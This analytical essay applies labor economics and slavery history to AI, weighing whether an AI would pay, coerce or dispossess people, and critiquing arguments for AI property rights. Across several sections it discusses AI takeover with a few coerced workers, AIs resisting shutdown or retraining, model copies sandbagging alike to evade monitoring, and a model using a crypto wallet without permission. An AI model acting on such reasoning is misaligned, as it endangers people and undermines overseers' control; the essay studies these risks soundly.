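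Family ties and the fear of sharing the same fate can protect people even when the law fails. Between January 1940 and August 1941, German doctors gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and other institutions, largely because they judged them unable to do useful work. Relatives began asking questions. On August 3, 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached that if the state could kill unproductive people, everyone would be in danger in old age, and so would soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler halted the gassing three weeks later.

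This protection was limited. Doctors kept killing patients by less visible means, drugs and starvation, and the death toll eventually exceeded 200,000. The regime had also started with patients whose relatives seldom visited. Soviet prisoners, who were starving in German camps that same month, had no relatives in Germany to protest, and no German expected to become one of them.

The same difference may affect ordinary welfare policy, since nearly everyone expects to grow old but most people do not expect to become severely disabled. According to the *World Social Protection Report*, only about 39 percent of people with severe disabilities receive a disability benefit, roughly half the share of older people who receive a pension. But disability is harder to verify than age, and many poor countries lack the officials to assess it, so expectations are probably only part of the reason.

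The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are harder to explain if only useful workers can be secure. In Qatar, citizens are roughly a tenth of the population, and foreigners do almost all the work in the private sector. Because the state earns its money from gas and oil, it needs neither its citizens' labor nor their taxes, and citizens have little power to vote the rulers out. Yet the state gives them well-paid public jobs, free health care and help with housing. Until reforms between 2018 and 2020, most foreign workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs, and many needed it to leave the country.

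Citizens of these states often have family or tribal ties to the people in power, and they staff much of the government. They could also revolt. In early 2011, within weeks of uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and unemployment benefits. Nearly all the direct benefits were for Saudi citizens, although foreigners did most of the private sector's work.

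## An AI as the employer

Suppose an AI has machines for every job, cares only about its own output, much as Domar's slaveholder cared only about profit, and cannot be restrained by any government. It would need people's work even less than the Gulf monarchies need their citizens' work, and it would have no human relatives. Today's AI systems, by contrast, depend on people for nearly everything physical.

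### Domar's test with an AI as the owner

In the earlier illustration of free and crowded land, a coerced worker produced a fifth less than a free one and cost 40 to feed and 15 to guard. Suppose a machine can do the same job. The worker's output is then worth no more than the machine costs, because the AI can use the machine instead. The figures below are invented, like the earlier ones, and assume people will accept a wage of 40, just enough to live on.

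| | Machine costs 5 | Machine costs 60 | Machine costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a free worker's output is worth | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Most a coerced worker's output is worth | 4 | 48 | 80 |
| Surplus from hiring at 40 | −35 | 20 | 60 |
| Surplus from coercion, guards cost 15 | −51 | −7 | 25 |
| Surplus from coercion, surveillance costs 1 | −37 | 7 | 39 |

If the machine costs 5, hiring someone at a living wage loses 35, and feeding and guarding a captive loses 51. Cheap surveillance hardly helps, because even with no guards the AI would spend 40 on food to get work worth 4.

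Smith may be entirely right here that willing people work better, but their better work is worth only 1 more per worker to the AI. Even if force ruined the work completely, paying would be better by only 5. In the past, payment worked best where the work needed care, initiative or knowledge that the master lacked, but an AI that can prune the vines itself for 5 doesn't need to motivate a pruner.

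Better offers elsewhere used to protect workers, but rival employers with the same machine would also pay no more than 5. People would have to rely on whatever could support them without a job, such as a plot of land, savings or a pension. Someone with such income might still sell some work for 2, leaving the AI a surplus of 3, but anyone without it could not survive on any wage the AI would offer. The AI would have no use for that person as a slave either, just as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's employer leaves low-value workers alone while force is expensive.

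Property is different, because land can be valuable to an AI even if its owner's work is not. The AI gains by taking it when

*V* > *C* + *L*,

where *V* is what the property would yield each year, *C* is the yearly cost of seizing and holding it, and *L* is the surplus the AI loses if the owner stops working for it. Suppose a household's land would yield 20, holding it would cost 6, and the household's work has been earning the AI 3. Taking the land gains 11 a year. If the work had been earning 60, as in the last column of the table, taking the land would lose 46. But valuable work protects property only if the seizure would end the work, and in South Africa losing their land pushed people into it.

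Thompson's claim that a patient AI would tax people rather than take everything, since ruined people produce little, comes down to one condition. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it could collect every year as a tax. If it values next year's income at δ times this year's, it prefers the tax when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

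With *S* = 100, *s* = 10 and *T* = 40, the AI prefers the tax if δ is at least two-thirds. This result depends on *s* being smaller than *T*. If machines could use the seized land to produce 70 a year, the AI would get more every year by taking everything from the owners, however patient it was.

Thompson extends the argument to slavery, and expects a patient AI to give slaves food, healthcare and education whenever these raise the total it can extract. But when a coerced worker's output is worth only 4, the AI gains little from this spending. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, and people might be able to pay it to limit pollution or other damage. But an AI with no use for human work may still want land and energy, and people cannot buy it off with things it could take.

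### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can gain from trading with an AI that is better than they are at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties gain from trade if each specializes in what it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Thompson uses this principle to explain why a superintelligence would leave zinc production to humans, because its processing power would be more useful in engineering.

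Suppose a computer with a robot arm can do 1,000 units of engineering or refine 100 kilos of zinc in an hour, and a person can do 1 unit of engineering or refine 10 kilos of zinc in the same time.

| | Engineering per hour | Zinc per hour | Engineering given up per kilo of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 units of engineering for each kilo of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. Both gain if the AI buys zinc from the person at any price between those amounts. At 1 unit per kilo, the person earns 10 units for an hour's work instead of the 1 they would produce by doing engineering, and the AI gets its zinc for a tenth of the engineering it would have given up to make it.

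The wage in this example also has an upper limit. The AI will never pay more than 10 units per kilo, so an hour of human work earns at most 100 units, which the computer produces in six minutes. If an hour of the computer's time rents for $300, the person can earn up to $30 an hour. If it rents for $2, the person can earn at most 20 cents. Both sides gain from trade in either case, but 20 cents an hour will not buy enough food.

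Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. Someone can always find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so the existence of jobs does not guarantee that workers can live on what they earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. Yudkowsky's example of horses illustrates this. Britain had more than 3 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always some wage at which they could all have stayed in work, but it was too low to cover their feed.

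People have fared much better than horses so far. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points to evidence that new human tasks have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. But people got those new tasks because machines could not do them, and AGI in Barnett's sense could do the new tasks too.

Comparative advantage also doesn't protect people from theft. The principle compares trading with not trading, and assumes that each side keeps what it owns. In the zinc example, someone who works ten hours a day saves the AI at most one hour of computing time. Suppose the land that grows this person's food could instead power the computer 24 hours a day. Taking the land would then give the AI 24 extra hours of computing a day, while trade would give it less than one, because it has to pay something for the zinc.

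### When computing power is scarce

Computing time might stay expensive, which would keep the ceiling on wages high. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages when computers can do any job but computing power, or compute, is limited at any moment and grows over time. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the work people do, *Q* is the compute assigned to the job, and α is how much compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo includes physical jobs, with computers controlling the machinery, and counts the energy they use as part of *Q*.

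Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can keep growing only if it gets more of that work or the work becomes ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests food, energy, science and logistics as examples. The economy can grow without more of other work, which is called supplementary and includes crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. As compute grows, AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

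This only appears to contradict Ricardo, who seems to imply that people should keep the bottlenecks in which they have a comparative advantage. Suppose AI did all the engineering and people refined all the zinc. Engineering would grow with the supply of computers, but zinc output would stay the same, and the shortage of zinc would soon limit total output. It would then make sense to use some computers to refine zinc. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

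If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + Σ *eH*),

where *H* is the number of people with a given skill, *e* is the compute needed to replace one of them in the most compute-intensive job they can do, and *A* is the output from one more unit of compute. The sum runs over all skills. People's work adds to output exactly as extra computers would, so the wage for each skill is *A* × *e*. If the compute needed to replace a nurse for a year could otherwise produce goods worth $60,000, the nurse earns $60,000. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise AI would take over those jobs too.

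Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising with the economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and that the world's computers could someday perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Even at 10<sup>18</sup> each, 10 billion people would supply only 10<sup>28</sup>. Labor's share of income would be practically zero, and nearly all income would go to whoever owned the computers.

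Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise some workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as they did before. Individual workers could still lose a great deal. The argument fails if the people in the zone have to compete with AI for land or energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, the total income from labor and land would rise, and people own the land. That reply works only if people keep their land, and an AI that could take the zone would have no reason to bid for it.

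Barnett is more pessimistic because he expects land and energy to remain scarce. His model includes land, *W*:

*Y* = *AL*<sup>a</sup>*K*<sup>b</sup>*W*<sup>c</sup>.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labor, which includes AI workers, and *K* is capital such as factories and roads. For illustration, let the exponents be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AI multiplies the labor force by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by 21 percent, and technology has to improve by 26 percent to offset the fall. Barnett thinks technological progress could keep up for many years, but not forever. He guesses that wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

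In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people die and labor becomes scarce again. Barnett argues that once AI can replace workers, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AI. He does not predict mass starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. Each of these would depend on someone with power respecting people's property or choosing to support them.

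Long before that point, AI could lower wages while leaving employment unchanged. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that even an AI no better than an average person can have this effect. Restrepo describes two ways the change could unfold. If compute is the limit, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that only a particular group of workers could do.

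Workers would also lose the leverage they get from striking. In Thompson's bleakest case, people facing an all-powerful AI still have that leverage, and can get paid by refusing to produce more than they need for themselves. But Restrepo writes that although the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, after AGI "we would not be missed."

### What AI still needs from people

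AI systems still need people to maintain and expand the power plants and data centers they run on. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described what AI systems would have to do if every human died. To survive, they would have to repair power plants and data centers. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build more data centers and power plants.

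Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. She debated the question with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee pointed to jobs such as climbing telephone poles, crawling under buildings to connect cables, and keeping a mine in Chile running. Machines might do 99 percent of such a job, but a person has to be there for the rest.

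Some of the most important knowledge is also missing from manuals. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out much of it by trial and error. Until AI learns it, these workers resemble the slave craftsmen whom masters had to reward, because they can withhold knowledge their employer lacks.

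The people who build data centers are also in demand. *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that electricians in Abilene, Texas, have been leaving for data center sites that pay at least triple. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that data centers are drawing workers away from homebuilding, and that wages for the skilled trades are outpacing homebuilders' wages in the states with the most data center building. The boom strengthens both the labor demand effect and the outside option effect, and employers have raised pay because these workers can leave.

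How long this lasts depends largely on robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model to reflect that mathematics is often easier for computers than picking things up. If physical bottleneck jobs take enough compute to automate, people can keep them for a long time, and labor keeps a share of income even as the economy grows.

Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots are not very useful yet. Cotra mainly blames their software. Lee thinks their hands, batteries and durability are also far from good enough. If companies made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would be making 100 million a year after a little more than 13 years, but the robots would be of little use if each broke down after a week.

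Davidson and Hadshar (2025) note in *The Industrial Explosion* that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They tentatively estimate that, with plenty of AI to do the thinking, robots could double their number in about a year by building more robots. They call their work a rough research note, and the estimate assumes that robots can already do every step.

One AI lab offers free plumbing, heating and electrical repairs in three cities in return for recordings of the tradespeople at work, which it uses to train robots, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*.

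Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median guess is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about how quickly better software can overcome hardware problems, and neither has much direct evidence on this. Lee relies on the slow spread of self-driving cars and delivery robots, but those projects did not have help from the much more capable AI that Cotra expects.

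### AI agents that hire people

A few AI systems have already hired people directly. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can post jobs and pay whoever does them. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that supplies were low and paid someone to deliver beer, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

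Most of the employers are human, however. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, studied 779 job listings on the site. According to labels that nobody can check, people posted 676 of them and AI agents posted 72. One of the human employers, a Hungarian artist, paid $70 for someone to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job."

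The site has far more people looking for work than jobs. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the company's figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), while Semafor counted about 11,000 job ads in February. Unlike the electricians in Abilene, most of these people are easy to replace, so they have little power to bargain for higher pay.

The site also shows that software can check simple work cheaply. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* describes how a worker sends a photo or location data to prove that he or she was in the right place, and the payment follows automatically. A photo can prove that someone delivered the beer but would not show whether an electrician had wired a building safely.

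If an AI agent doesn't pay, the worker cannot sue it, because no legal system recognizes an AI as a person. The worker would have to find the person or company behind it.

An AI that needs something may take it without the owner's consent instead of offering to pay. *This is How AI Gets Physical* (Huffman, 2026) quotes a news report that an OpenAI research model used a crypto wallet without permission when it needed to pay fees on a test version of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The tokens had little real value, and nobody was forced to work, so the case is not evidence about coerced labor.

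### Paying or coercing while AI still needs workers

An AI that still depended on people would face a choice much like the landowner's. Suppose a worker is worth 100 to the AI and rival employers offer 70. With the same costs as before, hiring leaves the AI 30, coercion with human guards leaves 25, and coercion with cheap surveillance leaves 39. If the surveillance also stopped most shirking, so that the coerced worker produced 95, coercion would leave 54.

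Davidson and Hadshar describe how such monitoring might work, though they have paid workers in mind. Once AI can do most mental work but little physical work, workers could wear cameras and microphones and receive instructions in real time. They estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. They suggest that wages for physical work might rise, but acknowledge that the extra output could mean less freedom and that workers who only follow instructions become easier to replace. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people would refuse.

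Governments could still make coercion less profitable than hiring. Suppose police have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering a coerced worker, and respond by cutting off power and chips worth 500 to the AI. That adds an expected cost of 50 a year. Coercion then loses 11 with cheap surveillance and earns only 4 even if surveillance stops most shirking, while hiring still earns 30. An AI that depends on human-run power plants has a lot to lose, so a government does not need to catch it often.

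Surveillance also cannot bring back someone who runs away. Without capable robots, an AI would need human guards, and it would have to pay or threaten them as well. Robots that could chase and hold people could probably also do much of those people's work. So there might be only a short period in which an AI could imprison workers without human guards and still want their labor.

An AI could coerce workers without guards. If it controlled payments, it could easily withhold wages, which is already the most common way of keeping people in forced labor. It could also use blackmail. Or a government might supply the force, as British courts did when they jailed workers who quit. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in rapid industrial growth driven by AI. If they do, much of the new physical work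 could be done in countries where workers have little protection.

As long as AI needs tens of millions of workers in many countries, nobody could coerce most of them in secret. Cotra worries more about when it needs only a few thousand or a few hundred, because a small number of people, coerced or willing, could then be enough for a takeover. An AI in that position would have a reason to use force, because some people would refuse the work at any price if they knew what it was for. It would have little reason to use force just to save on wages, since it could afford to pay generously. Paying a thousand people a million dollars each would cost $1 billion.

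## Published arguments from labor history to AI

AI systems today belong to the companies that build them. A company chooses what its models work on, keeps whatever they earn, and can delete a model that refuses a task and train a more obedient one. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, call this unfree labor in the nonprofit Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* and compare it with slavery, serfdom and forced labor in the Spanish colonies. They argue that once AI can do most human work, people will be much richer if AIs can own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them.

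Their argument is about AIs that are as intelligent as people, can carry out long plans of their own, and are partly misaligned, meaning they sometimes pursue goals their makers do not want.

### AI systems as unfree workers

The Windfall Trust essay cites the rise in Russian output after 1861, along with two cases from communist countries. Energy workers in East Germany produced less than half as much as those in West Germany. Soviet households grew 40 to 60 percent of the country's food on the roughly 3 percent of sown land that stayed private. These two cases are evidence about central planning more than about forced labor. East Germans worked for wages and could change jobs, though they could not leave the country. Soviet households used their plots for vegetables and animals, which need little land and a lot of work, and got some of the animal feed from the collective farms. Still, the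 plots suggest that people worked harder when they could keep what they produced.

Salib and Goldstein admit that unfree labor often made masters very rich. They see this as part of the problem, because a small group that profits from coercion will defend it long after it has become a burden on everyone else. Domar's slaveholder likewise compared only his own surplus with and without force. An AI company that would earn less from a free AI has no more reason to free it than the slaveholder had to free his slaves, so a government would probably have to require the company to do so.

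In their account, unfree labor makes a society poorer by reducing effort, discouraging invention, putting workers in the wrong jobs and leaving them without legal protection.

How much effort an overseer loses by using coercion depends on the job, as the contrast between cotton gangs and Russian serfs showed. Much of an AI's work is closer to the serf's, because research and programming require care and the overseer often knows less than the worker. Suppose a company has a 20 percent chance of catching a research AI that holds back, and a 15 percent chance of wrongly suspecting an honest one. By the formula for hoeing and grafting, the punishment then has to be 20 times as bad as the trouble of doing the work properly. If the AI expects the company to replace it soon anyway, the company has little left to threaten it with.

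The essay also claims that AIs are harder and more expensive to punish and monitor than people. The claim about monitoring is doubtful, because a company can record everything its AI does, run a thousand copies on the same task and compare the results. A planter who could have done this would have known at once how fast each person could work. Comparing the copies would fail to show what the AI can do only if every copy held back in the same way, but copies of one model might well do that.

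The essay points out that an unfree worker gains nothing from a discovery, and that Southern slaveholders opposed labor-saving machines. But planters eagerly adopted the cotton gin and better cotton seed, which made the people they owned more valuable. AI companies compete to make their own models obsolete, so they have less reason than slaveholders to resist new technology. Unpaid AIs also already make discoveries. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company judged it too dangerous to release publicly.

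Free workers tend to move to better-paid jobs, which are usually the more valuable ones. The Windfall Trust essay argues that OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best models do research for a competitor such as Anthropic. It also warns that an AI Einstein might end up answering customer complaints, because nobody offers it a salary that would show where it is most useful. Allen and colleagues' model of American slavery supports this argument for people, since much of the economic gain from emancipation came from letting them move. But a person can be in only one place, while a company can run the same model as both a researcher and a customer service agent, and can sell access to anyone who pays. Companies might still withhold their models from rivals, which may be a serious problem in AI research but is much smaller than the misallocation under slavery.

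The essay's point about law has better historical support. An AI cannot sign a contract or be sued, so the law applies to it only through its owner. Russian serfs had no standing in court either, so they could not enforce a lord's promise not to raise their dues. But a lord could earn their trust by keeping his word, as the Sheremetev family did. An AI company could likewise promise its AIs some computing time for their own purposes and build a reputation for keeping its word.

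It is harder to support the claim that people in general would gain. Salib and Goldstein imagine that free AIs end up consuming half of everything, and argue that faster growth will eventually more than make up for it. If the economy grows 10 percent a year with free AIs and 5 percent without them, after about 15 years it will be twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and from then on people will be better off with half. But if people's share keeps shrinking by 5 percent a year, they will always have less than they would have had without free AIs.

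This case for freeing AIs depends on whether other people would benefit, which the case for freeing slaves never did. American emancipation gives little reason to expect that they would, because most of the gains went to the freed people themselves, and workers who were already free may have lost slightly.

### When training shapes what a worker wants

A master bought a person who already wanted rest, family and freedom, and had to work against those wishes or bargain with them, whereas an AI company shapes what its workers want by training them. If a company could produce an AI that wanted to do its job well, it would need neither threats nor wages, which would remove the problem of effort and most of the problem of invention.

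The Windfall Trust essay answers that nobody knows how to do this reliably. It says that current systems sometimes misbehave and lie about it, resist being turned off, and hide what they can do. The analogy with unfree workers therefore holds only to the extent that training fails.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan asked why a company would build an AI that could demand wages. Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, thought Anthropic could fairly easily train a version of its model Claude to hand over most or all of its wages. Filan replied that a company able to do that could train the AI to do whatever the company liked, so property rights would add little.

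Filan's reply also applies to the argument about effort. An AI that is happy to give away its wages would presumably work just as hard without them. Pay can motivate only an AI that wants something for itself, and letting such an AI grow rich is risky.

Assadi expects the first capable AIs to be easy to align but later ones to drift from what their makers intended, and he wants property rights in place by then. The Mamluks of medieval Egypt are a precedent for this worry. Egypt's rulers bought them as boys, many from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and raised them in barracks to be loyal soldiers. The training worked well for the sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who built up a large Mamluk force. After he died, their loyalty did not extend to his son and heir, whom they killed in 1250, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. One case proves little about AI, but it suggests that shaping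 what workers want can succeed for a long time and still fail when circumstances change.

### Trade as a reason for peace

In their law review article, which concerns survival rather than prosperity, Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and AIs toward conflict. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it will shut the first one down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. They model the situation with invented payoffs.

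| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

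A law that only protected AIs from harm would not reliably help either. Suppose people could win 5,000 if the AI did not resist, and promised it 1,500 of that. The AI would accept, since fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if winning were worth only 3,999, no division could make both sides better off, because their alternatives total 4,000. People could also break the promise later, when keeping it became burdensome.

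Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. To trade this way, AIs need the right to enforce contracts, to own what they earn and to claim damages. These rights would also make punishment possible, since an AI with money can pay a fine. American slave codes relied on whipping partly because enslaved people had no property to forfeit.

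The calculation doesn't discount later gains, which are worth less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting them would generally just require more exchanges, but more exchanges are not enough if they happen too rarely. If resources earn 5 percent a year, having 5,000 now is as good as receiving 250 a year forever. With exchanges worth 3 each, trade would never be worth as much as an attack, however long it lasted, unless there were more than 83 exchanges a year.

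The model also counts no gains after the 5,000, although a victorious AI would keep the property it had seized. Like Thompson's patient AI, it could gain more each year by using that property than by dealing with the owners.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, peace requires trust. An AI that trades while people attack gets nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI does better by trading only if it sees at least an even chance that people will trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would show them that people intend to cooperate.

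The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, shows how much such a signal can matter. After officials there abolished slavery in 1793 and the French government confirmed this in 1794, the rebel general Toussaint Louverture changed sides and fought for France. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to take back control. Some of Louverture's generals joined it, then turned against it when they heard that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. France lost the colony, and in 1804 the new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* cites this massacre as a warning against keeping AIs without rights, but it is at least as much a warning against granting rights and then taking them back.

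Salib and Goldstein are open about their most fragile premise, which is that AIs will continue to value human labor. AIs might trade with people for land and materials at first, but only until the AIs had what they wanted. After that, Salib and Goldstein write, human labor "must remain valuable to AIs" or the incentive for peace disappears. They think it could remain valuable for a long time, because human hands may stay better than robots at some delicate jobs and AIs that learned from human writing might even like having people do certain things. Otherwise, their case depends on comparative advantage, which depends on what the AIs are short of.

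Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people do not need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs most, and it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." They suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. It might then run short of something else that people need, such as land.

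The model also leaves out forced labor, which powerful people have often imposed on useful workers. The AI can attack or trade, but it cannot enslave. In Spanish Peru, the silver mines gave the conquerors a strong reason to keep the local people alive, and also a reason to draft them into the mines. In Domar's model, too, lords bind peasants because their labor is valuable. The two arguments are therefore hard to reconcile. The safety article relies on useful workers being worth paying, while the Windfall Trust essay concedes that coercing them often made masters rich. History supports the claim that an AI would want to keep useful people alive, but gives much less reason to expect it to leave them free.

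Some of Salib and Goldstein's evidence concerns groups that traded as free parties. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and one review found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries with peace as with conflict. But in most of these cases each side could hurt the other. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and each side is equally likely to win, each can expect only 40 percent from fighting. An AI that was certain to win with little destruction could expect nearly everything. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would not restrain such an AI, though they think it would have to be extremely powerful.

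### If people have nothing left to offer

Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property even if human work were worth nothing, because they would depend on the same system of property themselves. If AIs took everything from people who had become useless, any AI that might become obsolete would risk the same treatment. It would then have less reason to work and invest, and the AIs that had done the taking would find less to buy.

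Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. He argues that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterward.

Assadi's example of a government that does take everything is "war communism," the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government seized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. In his interview with Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60 percent of their population.

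A civil war caused some of this collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking from people whose work they needed. A peasant who expects soldiers to take his grain plants less, just as a serf does less when he expects higher dues. Someone who does no work cannot respond this way, which is close to Filan's objection. He suggests that AIs could take property only from people who produce nothing.

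Assadi answers that less capable AIs would not trust this line. They are useful now, but newer models will replace them, and by then they will have savings to lose. Suppose the strongest AIs would gain 20 a year by taking everything people own, while weaker AIs still do useful work and own property worth 400. If the seizure makes the weaker AIs fear an extra 2 percent chance each year of losing that property, they will want about 8 more a year to keep working, and the strongest AIs will still come out 12 ahead. If they fear an extra 10 percent chance, they will want 40 more, and the strongest AIs will lose 20. The argument therefore depends on how likely the weaker AIs think it is that their property will be taken too.

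Past seizures did not always frighten other owners. The closest American parallel to the Alaska example is the Thirteenth Amendment. In 1865, after a war that killed more than 600,000, it ended slaveholders' property in people, most of it in a minority of the states, without compensation. Investors elsewhere did not conclude that their farms and railroads would be next, because they could see a clear difference between owning a person and owning a railroad. The country's railroad network doubled over the following eight years.

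Japan drew the line almost exactly where Filan suggests. During the American occupation after the Second World War, the government made absentee landlords sell all their farmland for payments that inflation had made nearly worthless, and resold it to the tenants who worked it. Farm output and private investment both grew.

Russia's experience is more favorable to Assadi. Peasants seized the nobles' estates in 1917 and 1918. After Lenin let them sell their grain again in 1921, harvests recovered to nearly their prewar level within about five years, although the nobles never got their land back. Until then, taking land from people who did not farm it had done no lasting harm to farming. But from 1929 Stalin forced the peasants themselves to surrender their land to collective farms. They lacked the protection of Japanese farmers, whose votes no government could ignore. The Japanese farmers'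 political power, probably more than respect for property in general, kept land seizures there from going further.

Filan and Assadi also disagree about whether AIs would become obsolete. Assadi himself suggested that AIs might avoid it through constant upgrades, and asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan replied that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while the brain did not evolve that way. Assadi pointed out that a digital copy of a human brain might be easier to improve. Labor history is no guide here, because no earlier worker could be rebuilt to keep up with a machine.

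Assadi thinks that even a group of AIs that could never become obsolete would hesitate to take human property, because weaker AIs might stop working or demand higher wages. Filan objects that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Slaveholders could not copy themselves, so they depended on the people they coerced. Assadi responds that AIs under attack could destroy their own computers, and that small, cheap AIs would still be better for simple jobs.

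The removal of the Cherokee also gives reason to doubt that a shared legal system protects the weaker side. Assadi accepts that European settlers took everything from the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, but attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any common law or government to negotiate with. Neither explanation fits the Cherokee well. They had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and modern farms, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor against the state of Georgia. The army still forced them west in 1838. Assadi calls their removal irrational because other tribes learned from it not to trust American promises, which made later wars more likely. That may be true, but the settlers' own property stayed secure while they took the Cherokee's land.

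Assadi's argument requires many AIs that differ in ability and cannot coordinate perfectly, because nobody could threaten a single dominant AI. Such an AI could emerge if AI rapidly improved itself through software alone, which Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance. He puts the risk of an outcome like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

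### Living off assets

Barnett, who thinks AI could push wages below subsistence, also argues that people might not need wages because they could live on land, businesses and investments, as many retirees do. He answers the objection that AIs would be far stronger by arguing that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, yet the law keeps most people safe. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he adds that AIs with rights would have less reason to deceive people, and that granting rights would cause few problems if AIs proved easy to align.

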